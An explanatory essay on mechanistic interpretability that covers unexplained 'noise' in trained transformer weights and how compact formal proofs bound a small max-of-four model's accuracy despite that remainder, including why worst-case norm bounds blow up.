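# Unstructured noise in trained weights and the limits of complete explanations of neural networks

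## What an explanation of a network leaves over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Researchers find patterns among the numbers inside the network and describe what those patterns do. Such a description may account for nearly all of the network's performance and still leave out many of the numbers. The numbers that an explanation does not account for are its remainder. Much of the remainder has no pattern that anyone can see, and researchers disagree about whether that matters.

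### Weights, activations and attention heads

A neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix (a table of numbers), applies a simple function to each result, and passes the new list on to the next matrix. Each round of this is roughly a layer. A common choice for the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of the matrices are the weights. Training adjusts them gradually until the outputs fit the training examples, and after that they stay the same for every input. The intermediate lists are the activations, which change with the input.

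Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own list of activations, and each layer reads that list and adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. A head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O. To score each token it can draw on, the head multiplies the current token's activations by Q and that token's activations by K, then measures how well the two results match. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The head then multiplies each token's activations by V, averages the results according to the shares, and multiplies the average by O before adding it to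 the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this computation splits into two independent halves. The product of Q and K determines which tokens the head copies from, and the product of V and O determines what it copies.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one head, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average the models got 99.92% of inputs right. In the QK half, a token's attention score hardly depends on which token is attending to it, and rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number's size. Because softmax is exponential, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The largest number therefore gets the most attention, and the OV half copies it to the output. This is the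 whole explanation, though the network has thousands of weights.

### Reverse engineering and ablation

Elhage and colleagues compare explaining a network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

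A description also has to be shorter than the thing it describes, or it explains little. Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem with one-layer language models. They could multiply out the matrices of an attention head until every entry had a plain meaning, such as how much seeing one word raises the chance of another. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single expanded OV matrix has around 2.5 billion entries. They wrote that the algorithm was no longer a mystery, but that there were far too many entries for anyone to keep in mind.

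The usual test is ablation, which replaces part of the network with something uninformative to see whether performance falls. The replacement can be zero or, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the part's average activation over many inputs. A related test uses the activation from a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of inserting activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

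Gross and colleagues used the zero version on a second term in their models' attention scores, one that depends on a number's position in the list. The term's entries are small, about 0.31 on average. Setting the whole term to zero changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993, well within the spread between models. The researchers concluded that the order of the numbers plays no part in the attention pattern.

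With four numbers there are only 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. Nobody can do this for a language model, so an ablation can show only that a part made little difference on the inputs tested. Sharkey and colleagues add that replacing a part can push the network into states unlike any that occurred in training, where it may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the part's normal role.

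### A pattern plus a remainder

Ablation requires a candidate for what to keep and what to remove. Singular value decomposition is one standard way to get a candidate for a matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which is one pattern across the columns, repeated in every row at a different strength. Each piece has a singular value, which gives its overall size. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the sum of their pieces is a good copy of the matrix, called a low-rank approximation.

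Here is an invented matrix with four rows and three columns. The rows can represent tokens that attend, the columns tokens they might attend to, and the entries attention scores.

| | Whole matrix | Strongest piece | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 21.2, 29.0, 60.1 | 20, 30, 60 | 1.2, −1.0, 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 20.0, 31.4, 59.3 | 20, 30, 60 | 0.0, 1.4, −0.7 |
| Row 3 | 20.0, 28.6, 60.7 | 20, 30, 60 | 0.0, −1.4, 0.7 |
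| Row 4 | 18.8, 31.0, 59.9 | 20, 30, 60 | −1.2, 1.0, −0.1 |

The singular values are 140, 2.8 and 1.4. The strongest component can be described in one line: the scores are 20, 30 and 60 whichever token is attending. It leaves out about 0.05% of the matrix, measured by the sum of the squared entries.

The real attention matrix in the four-number models is 64 by 64 and looks much the same. Gross and colleagues found a largest singular value of around 7,800 and a second of around 13. The large piece is the rule that bigger numbers get higher scores. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a March 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Gross recalled that replacing the full matrix with its strongest piece slightly improves the network, so by the usual standard the rest does nothing. But the rest is not zero. Also removing the strongest patterns from each of the four matrices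 whose product is the attention matrix leaves something that looks, in his words, "roughly random".

Gross calls this structureless noise, and a workable definition is a remainder for which nobody knows a description shorter than a list of its values. The definition has to mention what people know because noticing a pattern can shorten the description. In the invented matrix, the last row of the remainder is the first row with its signs flipped, and the third row is the second with its signs flipped. A reader who notices this can write down six numbers instead of twelve, which halves the apparent noise without changing the matrix.

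Something similar has happened with real networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. People would do this with simple carrying, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms (combinations of waves), which researchers understood only in retrospect. Until then, there was no known short description of the weights, even though they carried out an exact algorithm.

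### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Remainders also arise because networks reuse their own space. A feature, in this field, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write an activation vector h as a sum of feature directions wᵢ, each scaled by the value fᵢ of its feature:

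h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

A space with m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. If the number of features, d, is larger than m, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up part of another, which is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes tiny trained networks that arranged five features as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, a reading along a neighbour's direction gives 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) instead of 0. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes this error but lowers the true feature's reading to 0.69. If both neighbours of an absent feature have the value 1, the false reading is 0.62 before the subtraction and 0.31 after it, so an error remains. The arrangement is therefore useful when features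 are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this mixture. It is a small, separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. It multiplies an activation vector by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a ReLU or a similar function, and multiplies by a second matrix to rebuild the original vector. Training rewards a close copy and few non-zero entries in the long list. Each entry goes with one direction from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature a person can recognise. The copy is never exact. Researchers call the difference between the activation and its copy the SAE error, or sometimes dark matter. It is a remainder in the activations, just as the small numbers in the table are a remainder in the weights.

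### Three kinds of remainder

Some leftover values have no real effect on the output. In his conversation with Filan, Gross described a mass of small numbers like this that more or less average out to zero. The position term in the four-number models fits this description.

Gross distinguished this from noise that comes from other circuits, where a circuit is a group of weights that together carry out a task. These values do nothing useful in the place under study, but setting them to zero would disrupt something important elsewhere. Superposition makes such noise hard to avoid. If two layers both store overlapping features, the connections between the features overlap too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the unwanted connections interference weights. They are part of what the network computes, but they make its predictions worse or at best do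 not help.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a follow-up to that note, identifies an interference weight in a trained transformer. The paper multiplies out the matrices of a one-layer model to get the direct connection between every pair of units, which turns 2.9 million weights into about 331 million. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so the connection can only do harm. The harm is slight because other parts of the model outweigh the connection. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats.

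That figure also shows that the two kinds are hard to separate. Most of those connections do almost nothing on real text, like Gross's harmless noise. But they come from matrices that every other connection shares, so deleting one in the expanded version does not match any simple change to the original weights. The researchers also found that connections range gradually from effective to ineffective, with no gap between them.

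The remaining kind is structure that nobody has recognised yet. The weights of the modular-addition network belonged here until someone worked out the network's method. SAE errors may belong here in part, since Sharkey and colleagues report that much of the error is predictable from the activation itself, which would not be true of pure noise. Until someone recognises it, this kind looks just like the other two. Shi and colleagues use a single symbol for whatever their features leave out, defined as "unmodeled structure or noise".

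### Five responses

Researchers have responded in five ways to what an explanation of a network leaves over. One is to look for the missing structure until little or nothing is left unexplained, as happened with modular addition.

Researchers can also leave the noise unexplained and prove a bound on the damage it could do, however its values combine. Gross and colleagues do this in their compact proofs, which give guarantees about a network's performance and take much less computation to check than running the network on every input.

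A looser approach treats the remainder as random and estimates its typical effect instead of its worst-case effect. Gross connects this with the heuristic arguments of the Alignment Research Center, which also funded his work on proofs. On his reading, which he says is not the Center's, one could prove things about the structured parts of a network and make a probabilistic estimate for the rest.

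Others would remove the remainder by changing the network. When he spoke to Filan, Gross was advising projects that train a network further to suppress the noise that does nothing, until the network is simple enough for a proof. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead trains transformers from scratch in which the vast majority of weights are zero.

Finally, one can ignore it. Olah and colleagues think this is quite likely acceptable for interference weights when the purpose is alignment, which means making sure an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend. They are not fully convinced, and write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny".

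## How a proof handles the weights it does not explain

A guarantee about a network has to account for the weights that an explanation skips, because they could still change an answer. Gross and colleagues found a way to do this without explaining those weights, and they tried it on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers.

### A claim, a computation and an argument

Their theorems all have the same form: a network's average score over its inputs is at least some number b. Written out,

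s̄ = average of f(correct answer, network's output) ≥ b

where f scores a single output. Gross and colleagues use accuracy, so f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every possible input counts equally.

A proof of such a claim uses a computation C and an argument Q. C takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true average score. The proof for a particular network consists of Q and a record of C returning b on that network's weights.

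Because Q holds for any weights, a mistake in the researchers' understanding cannot make the theorem false. Gross and colleagues reverse engineered one of their models closely and then ran the same computations on all 151. If one of the others had worked differently, C would have returned a low but still correct lower bound for it.

Q takes up far less space than even the weights, so the researchers ignore it and measure a proof's length by the number of additions and multiplications needed to run C. They also work out how this number grows with the size of the network and its inputs. They measure how tight a bound is by dividing b by the true accuracy. Q applies to exact numbers, whereas computers round them. The researchers leave this gap open but expect existing methods to close it.

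Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk on the project, gives the simplest choice of C in a few lines of code, a loop that runs the network on every possible input and divides the number of right answers by the number of inputs. This brute-force proof yields the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. At the opposite extreme, a proof can state that accuracy is never below 0%, which takes no computation but is vacuous (true but useless). Someone who understands nothing about the network can prove any bound in between by running it on some of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong. Running a nearly perfect network on a tenth of its inputs proves that its accuracy is at least about 10%. The slides use this tradeoff between computation and the strength of the bound as the baseline that a proof based on understanding the network has to beat.

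### Assuming the worst about the remainder

An ordinary ablation replaces the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which replaces those parts with whatever values hurt performance most. If the network still gives the right answer, it must also give the right answer with its real weights, because they cannot hurt performance more than the replacements do.

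A proof that leaves some weights unexplained needs a limit on how large the leftover values can be. In the invented table of attention scores above, the pattern was 20, 30 and 60, and no entry of the remainder was larger than 1.4 in absolute value. Those facts are enough to prove that the third token wins, because in the worst case its score drops to 58.6 and the second token's rises to 31.4. Once the limit is established, nobody has to check the individual leftover values again. If the only available limit were 20, the worst case would be 40 against 50 and the proof would fail, even if the real remainder were harmless.

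Working out the worst case separately for every input would save no computation over brute force. Gross and colleagues therefore group the inputs and replace each group with an artificial input that is at least as hard as any of its members, a step they call relaxation. The artificial input may be one that could never occur. For example, it might combine the attention drawn by one number with the wrong answers encouraged by another.

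This creates a tradeoff between a short proof and a tight bound. Larger groups leave fewer cases to check, but the artificial input for a larger group has to be harder. If the network fails on that input, the proof has to count every input in the group as wrong, including the many that the network gets right.

### The network under test

The models are deliberately tiny, each with a single attention head and none of the other layers that transformers usually have. They use 64 possible tokens, and each token's activations are a list of 32 numbers. The matrix sizes add up to 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained each model on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. They chose lists of four tokens because that was the longest length for which they could run the brute-force proof, which gives them the true accuracy to compare with the results of every other proof.

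The network scores each possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. It computes the scores at the last position in the list, so the last number attends to the others. The scores come from two routes. In one, the head attends to the largest number and copies it, as described above. In the other, which the researchers call the direct path, the last number's activations bypass the head and go straight to the output. The direct path's entries are small and contribute almost nothing to performance.

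Attention and copying each split further into a part that depends on the numbers and a part that depends on their positions. With the direct path, that makes five matrices, and every proof shorter than brute force uses them.

The explanation is slightly wrong in places. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists.

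### From brute force to the cheapest proof

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies. The table gives the main steps, with averages over the 151 models. The researchers rounded the operation counts to powers of two.

| Proof | What it uses | Accuracy bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | The separate routes; position hardly matters; only the largest number should get attention | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
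| Sub-cubic | Also: attention depends on a number's size, hardly at all on which number is attending | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention | Also: one pattern makes up nearly all of the attention matrix | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Cheapest attention | The same, without multiplying out the matrices behind the leftover | 0.316 | 2²¹ |
| Cheapest attention and direct path | The same shortcut for the direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ |

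The cubic proof is named for the computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of tokens. In the list 12, 30, 50, 7, the head should attend from the last number, 7, to the largest, 50. The 12 and the 30 can draw attention away from 50 and add to the scores of wrong answers. Gross and colleagues prove that a list that mixes two such numbers is never worse than a list that repeats the worse one. So if the network answers 50 for both 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 30, 50, 7, whatever the order of the first three numbers, it also answers 50 for the original list.

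The proof therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. Judging by the loops in the published algorithm, that leaves about 179,000 cases out of 16.8 million. The proof then counts how many full lists the successful cases cover. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and the other two are both below 50. If 48 of the 50 smaller values pass the check, the proof covers every list whose two other numbers come from those 48. That is 3 × 48² = 6,912 lists out of a possible 7,500, with the factor of 3 because 50 can be in any of the first three places.

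The cubic proof loses less than five percentage points of accuracy and needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force. By the paper's counts, the same number of operations would run the network on only about four lists, so a baseline that uses no understanding of the network would prove almost nothing.

A proof that takes less than cubic time cannot check every combination of largest, last and other number. The explanation lets it skip this check because a number well below the largest gets very little attention. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, copying the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. A smaller number that got all the attention could typically push a wrong answer forward by about 43 points. But a number one below the largest gets only about a third as much attention as the largest, so it pushes the wrong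 answer forward by about 13 points, and a number three below does so by about 1.1. How the head copies a smaller number can therefore change the answer when that number is close to the largest, but otherwise has little effect.

The sub-cubic proof fixes a gap, usually between 1 and 5, for each choice of a list's largest and last numbers. It checks together all lists whose other numbers are at least that far below the largest, and counts closer lists as wrong. The researchers estimate that leaving out these near ties loses about 6.9% of lists. Finding the gaps is slow, and a naive search takes longer than brute force, but the proof's length includes only the finished table of gaps and the check of each entry.

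The bound falls much further than 6.9%, because the shorter calculation also takes the worst value of each of several quantities separately. Suppose two contributions to a score are +10 and −10 when the largest number in the list is 50, and −10 and +10 when it is 20. Their sum is zero in both cases, but each has a worst value of −10, so a proof that treats them separately has to allow for a sum of −20, which no list produces.

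Gross and colleagues fix part of this with the "mean+diff trick". If one contribution barely changes with some variable, they average it over that variable, add the average to the other contribution, and take the worst case of the sum. They take a separate worst case only for the small deviations from the average. The trick raises the sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702, while the number of operations stays at about 2²¹.

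The remaining steps reduce the computation needed for the attention matrix, which is the product of four smaller matrices. The low-rank proof describes the matrix by its strongest pattern and adds a limit on everything else, which loses little accuracy. The version that takes the least computation finds this limit without multiplying the leftover pieces of the four matrices together. Its bound drops to 0.316 because the proof has to allow for small leftovers reinforcing one another. Applying the same shortcut to the direct path lowers the bound to 0.283.

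A bound of about 0.3 shows only that the network does at least slightly better than a rule that always repeats the last number in the list, which is right 25.8% of the time. Some proof strategies give far weaker bounds. One that uses a cruder limit for the direct path guarantees an accuracy of 0.0000034, or about 57 lists out of 16.8 million, most likely lists that repeat a single number.

The operation counts for the last four rows hardly differ because the model is so small and all four proofs still multiply out the copying matrices in full. The savings show only in how the number of operations grows with model size. With v tokens and activations of length d, multiplying out the attention matrix takes on the order of v²d operations, the low-rank method takes about vd², and the fastest method takes about vd, which is proportional to the number of weights. For a model with 50,000 tokens and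 activations of length 1,000, those counts are 2.5 trillion, 50 billion and 50 million.

The proofs also carry over to longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more models, with lists of up to 20 numbers. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed at least 88.4% accuracy. However, the task and the kind of network were the same simple ones as before, and ordinary transformers have layers that these arguments do not cover.

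### Where ablation and proof disagree

The position-dependent part of the attention scores shows most clearly how a proof differs from ordinary interpretability work. Setting this part to zero left average accuracy at 0.9993, and an interpretability researcher would normally conclude that it is unimportant. But it is not zero in the real network, so every proof has to either include its actual values or allow for their worst effect.

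By itself, the allowance is small enough for the proof to work. The entries average 0.31 in size. Suppose position lowers the largest number's attention score by that much and raises the score of the number just below it by the same amount. The largest number still gets about 1.9 times as much attention as its neighbour, down from 3.4 times.

A proof's guarantee weakens when it combines several allowances for unexplained weights. The position term in attention, the position term in copying, the direct path and the leftover in the attention matrix may each be harmless alone. A proof that uses little compute assumes that all of them have their worst effect at the same time, which happens on no real input. Ablation measures the effect of one particular replacement for the weights, but the proof covers every replacement within the limits, and most of those are much worse than the real weights.

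So a network can perform well even when the proven lower bound on its accuracy is low. Testing these models on every input gives an accuracy of 0.9992, and the bound is only 0.316 because the proof that takes less compute could not rule out more errors. If a network is too large to test on every input, we could not tell whether a low bound came from a weak proof or a bad network.

The bounds still partly reflect how good an explanation is. The explanation fits a model better when its attention matrix is closer to a single pattern, and among the 151 models, those with a better fit tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same kind. With one method, the bound rose by about two percentage points for every extra 100 in the ratio between the two largest singular values. The trend accounts for about 41% of the variation between models, and for 22% to 42% in the models with longer lists.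 Gross and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds, which seems a fair reading of a loose correlation among very similar networks.

A proof gives a pessimistic bound, but the bound covers all 64⁴ lists, including any that a tester would not think to try. Because the proof handles the lists in separate groups, a researcher can reweight the groups to get a bound for a different mix of inputs. Most earlier formal verification of neural networks showed only that small changes to a given input do not change the output.

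### Counting what is left unexplained

Gross and colleagues also measured how much of a network each proof leaves unexplained. They separate the parts of a proof that rest on understanding from the parts that treat the network as a black box, meaning a table of values. The number of values in those tables is the proof's unexplained dimensionality. Brute force treats the whole network as one table, with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ lists, which makes 64⁵ values, or 2³⁰. The cubic proof needs only the five matrices. Three are 64 by 64 and two are 64 by 4, so together they hold 12,800 values, about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³ values unexplained.

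The cubic proof has 12,800 values, more than the network's 8,320 weights, but Gross and colleagues are compressing the record of running the network on every input, not the description of the weights. The weights determine every answer the network gives, but a list of them does not show how accurate the network is until somebody runs it. Going from lists of four to lists of 20 adds only 512 weights, for the extra positions, but raises the number of operations needed to run the network on every input from 2⁴⁷ to 2¹⁴⁸.

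This choice matters for structureless noise, which has no known short description and so blocks any attempt to shorten the list of weights. A short proof may still be possible. C has to read each noisy value at least once, but if an easily computed bound on their combined effect is tight enough, the proof does not need to explain them further.

Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Unexplained dimensionality is a rough measure, though, because it counts the values that a proof takes as given, not how tightly the proof limits their effect. The low-rank proof and the attention proof that takes the least compute both leave 2¹² dimensions unexplained, yet one guarantees 0.675 and the other 0.316.

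Proofs that use more understanding of the network often give worse bounds, which the Topos Institute slides list as a puzzle. Gross and colleagues attribute this to comparing proofs of different lengths. Understanding makes shorter proofs possible, and shorter proofs lose more detail. Among proofs of similar length, a more faithful account of the network gives a tighter bound.

The part of the proof that covers copying was hard to shorten. The head has to pass 64 different numbers through activations of length 32, and the researchers do not understand how the weights do this well enough to bound the result without multiplying out the matrices. Every proof strategy does this multiplication in full except brute force, which never uses the matrices separately.

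## Why small errors in the weights grow into a useless bound

On average, the guarantee for the four-number models falls from 0.675 to 0.316 when the proof stops multiplying out the leftover part of the attention matrix, even though that part does almost nothing in the real networks. Gross and colleagues traced this loss closely in one model, trained from random seed 123, where an error of about 2 became a bound of 2,732.

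### Four matrices of noise

The attention matrix is the product of four smaller matrices, with Q and K in the middle and two outer matrices that list every token's activations. In this model, the product's largest singular value is just over 7,440 and the next is just under 15.

A proof that takes little compute has to use the one strong pattern without computing the whole product. Gross and colleagues take the strongest patterns out of each matrix separately, two from each outer matrix and one each from Q and K. Each outer matrix then becomes a sum of three pieces, and Q and K each become a sum of two. Multiplying the sums together gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. In 35 of these, at least one piece is a single pattern, which makes the whole product a single pattern that is easy to compute exactly. The remaining product multiplies the four leftovers, which look like noise, and the proof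 needs a limit on their combined effect.

Each row holds the scores that one token gives out. Adding 5 to every score in a row doesn't change the shares of attention, so the bound only has to cover differences within a row. Gross and colleagues multiplied the four leftover matrices together to get the actual values. The largest difference within any row was just under 1.85, and the largest single entry was barely over 1. Gross's slides for a seminar talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, show the four matrices next to the figure 1.85, with "How???" written underneath.

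### Limits from the size of each matrix

The obvious way to bound a product of matrices is to multiply their sizes. One measure of a matrix's size is its top singular value, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Multiplying a matrix by a vector with a 1 in one place, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere subtracts one entry of each row from another. That vector has length √2, so two entries in the same row can differ by at most √2 times the top singular value.

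The product of the leftovers has a top singular value of about 7.6, which gives a bound of 10.7, already almost six times the true value. The bound is so large because it has to cover the case where the vector points along the direction the matrix stretches most and the whole result falls in a single row.

Finding that singular value still requires multiplying some of the matrices together. A proof can avoid this by multiplying the top singular values of the four matrices instead, since the top singular value of a product is never larger than the product of the individual top singular values. The four values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so their product is about 30 and the limit becomes 43. The true difference could be that large only if each matrix's output pointed exactly along the most sensitive direction of the next matrix.

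The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is the fastest measure of size to compute, taking one pass through the weights. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is close to the top singular value when one pattern dominates. For the whole attention matrix, with singular values of 7,440 and 15, the two measures are almost identical. A noise matrix has many singular values of similar size, so its Frobenius norm is much larger than its top singular value. The Frobenius norms of the four leftovers are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and the resulting limit is 2,732.

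Gross and colleagues call this bound unusably large, but they know of no better bound on the top singular value that is faster to verify than computing all the singular values. The Frobenius norm of the product of the four matrices is only about 12, which would give a bound of 17. Nearly all of the excess therefore comes from multiplying the four matrices' norms together, and very little from using the Frobenius norm in place of the top singular value.

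The limit is also of little use for telling which model has the larger error. Across the 151 models, the true difference averages 1.99 with a standard deviation of 0.68, about a third of the mean, while the Frobenius limit averages 2,670 with a standard deviation of 140, about 5%. The sizes of the leftovers hardly change between training runs, whereas the true error depends on how the four matrices happen to align.

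### The row-difference inequality

Gross and colleagues do much better with an inequality built for differences within a row. Take one row a of a matrix A and multiply it by a matrix B. Entry i of the result is the sum over k of a_k B_ki, so the difference between entries i and j is

(aB)_i − (aB)_j = Σ_k a_k (B_ki − B_kj) ≤ Σ_k |a_k| × spread_k

where spread_k is the largest entry in row k of B minus the smallest. The inequality holds because B_ki − B_kj can never be above spread_k or below −spread_k, whichever two columns i and j are. Taking the largest value of the right-hand side over all the rows of A gives a limit for the whole product AB.

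As an invented example, let a be (1, −1) and let the rows of B be (3, 1) and (2, 1). The product aB is (1, 0), so its entries differ by 1. The rows of B have spreads of 2 and 1, so the inequality gives a bound of 3. The true difference is 2 − 1 because a gives the two rows opposite signs, but the bound adds the spreads. With more than two columns, the bound also uses the worst pair of columns for each row separately, although the true difference uses the same pair for every row.

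Gross and colleagues first multiplied most of the matrices together and applied the inequality only once. This gave a bound of 7.94, better than the 10.7 from the top singular value. Removing a second pattern from Q and K before multiplying lowered the bound to 5.67. Adding the mean+diff trick made almost no difference, because removing the strongest patterns had already removed the averages.

We can also apply the inequality repeatedly. We start with the spreads in the last matrix, weight them by the absolute values in the third to get a new list, and continue leftward through the first matrix. This reads each of the 6,144 entries once, while multiplying the four matrices in full takes about 262,000 multiplications. The resulting bound is 97.

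The conversion in the table's last column is not from the paper. The network divides its attention scores by the square root of 32, about 5.66, before the softmax. In this model, the divided score rises by about 1.22 for each step up in a number's size. Dividing an error by 5.66 and then by 1.22 therefore converts it into steps between neighbouring numbers.

| How the proof gets the limit | Are the matrices multiplied? | Largest row difference | In steps between numbers |
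|---|---|---|---|
| True value | Fully | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row-difference inequality, more patterns removed | Partly | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Row-difference inequality | Partly | 7.94 | 1.2 |
| Top singular value of the product | Partly | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Product of four top singular values | No | 43 | 6.2 |
| Row-difference inequality, repeated | No | 97 | 14 |
| Product of four Frobenius norms | No | 2,732 | 396 |

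### What the limit does to the guarantee

The proof subtracts the error limit from the largest number's lead in attention. The true error is worth 0.3 steps, too little to cancel even the lead that 50 has over 49. A limit worth 14 steps could cancel the lead that 50 has over 36, so the proof has to treat every list with a lead that small as a possible failure. The Frobenius limit could cancel even the largest possible gap between the 64 numbers, 63 steps, so only lists that repeat a single number would be safe.

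To estimate the effect of a limit of 14 steps, suppose a proof can handle only lists in which every number either equals the largest or is at least 15 below it. About 50⁴ lists qualify, or 6.25 million out of 16.8 million (37%). The real proof must also allow for other errors, so its guarantee should be somewhat lower.

Gross and colleagues got a guarantee of 0.784 for this model when they multiplied out most of the attention matrices and handled the direct path exactly. Using less computation on the direct path lowered the guarantee to 0.635. It fell to 0.293 when the proof no longer multiplied any of the matrices together, and this last drop came from the leftover attention terms alone. Averaged over all the models, the same change lowered the guarantee from 0.601 to 0.281.

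### Random signs and worst cases

The four matrices are one case of a general pattern. Suppose a calculation adds up n errors, each either +1 or −1. In the worst case they all have the same sign and the total has size n. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel. Squaring the total gives n squares, each equal to 1, plus products of different errors, which are equally often +1 and −1 and so average zero. The average squared total is therefore n, and the typical total has size about √n.

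If 32 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, the typical size of their total is about 5.7, and the worst case is 32. For a million such errors, the typical size is 1,000 and the worst case is 1,000,000. Wider networks add up more errors, so the worst case becomes less informative about the typical total.

Each entry in the product of the four leftovers is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, one for each route through the three places where the matrices join. If the terms had size 1 and random signs, they would add up to about 181. In the worst case they would add up to 32,768, which is 181 times as much. The Frobenius norms of the four leftovers multiply to 1,932, about 160 times the norm of their product, which is 12. Treating the matrices as unrelated would therefore have given a good estimate of the product's norm.

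Numerical analysts met the same difficulty with rounding. A computer rounds the result of every operation, and the traditional bound on the total error grows in proportion to n, the number of operations. In 16-bit arithmetic a single rounding can be off by about 0.0005 in relative terms, so after 2,000 operations the bound reaches 100% of the answer. By an old rule of thumb, the typical error grows with the square root of n instead. The square root of 2,000 is about 45, so the typical error would be nearer 2%. Higham and Mary (2019) proved this rule in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, under the assumption that rounding errors are independent and average zero.

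Independence is harder to justify for a trained network. Its weights are fixed numbers that training has adjusted together, so the leftovers in one matrix may be related to those in the next. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftovers with random draws, the largest row difference was about 1.31, somewhat smaller than the real one. A proof therefore has to establish independence before relying on it.

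### Wider and deeper networks

Researchers who verify networks without explaining them encounter the same growth in error. Their standard method, interval bound propagation, computes a range of possible values for each activation from the ranges in the previous layer. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates how wide these ranges become in a network with random weights and no ReLUs. With two layers, the ratio of the true range to the computed one shrinks as one over the square root of the width. At a width of 500, the ratio is about 0.056, so the computed range is about 18 times as wide as the true one. Adding ReLUs changes that figure by a factor of only about 1.4.

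Scaled down to a width of 32, this rule gives a loss of about a factor of 4.5 per multiplication. In the four-number model, one use of the row-difference inequality raised the error from 1.85 to 7.94, a factor of 4.3. Three uses raised it to 97, a factor of 52, or a little under 4 per use. The bound thus loosens about as much for a trained network's leftovers as it would for random weights.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* also proves that the ratio falls exponentially with the number of layers, because the losses multiply. By its formula, the computed range for ten layers of width 500 is at least 1.8 million times too wide.

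This happens even if the layers only rotate their inputs, as *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows for networks built from orthogonal matrices, which never lengthen a vector. The paper calls it the wrapping effect. Suppose a square runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. After a 45-degree turn, the smallest upright square that contains it runs from −1.41 to 1.41. If we turn that larger square by 45 degrees, draw a new upright square around it, and keep repeating this, then after eight turns the original square is back where it began, but the upright square runs from −16 to 16. The bound grows even though the error doesn't, because each new upright square includes corners that the turned square does not reach, and the next turn includes those corners as if they were possible values.

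An explanation of the network does not remove the problem. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, tries to make proofs automatically with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers at once with one list of features. The researchers limit the gap between the real activations and the crosscoder's version, one layer after another:

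error after layer l ≤ K_l × (error after layer l − 1) + new error from layer l

K_l is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. For a layer that is just a matrix, K_l is the top singular value, so this bound generalizes the calculation that gave 43 above. If every layer has a constant of 1.5 and adds a new error of 0.1, the bound is about 11 after ten layers and about 665 after twenty.

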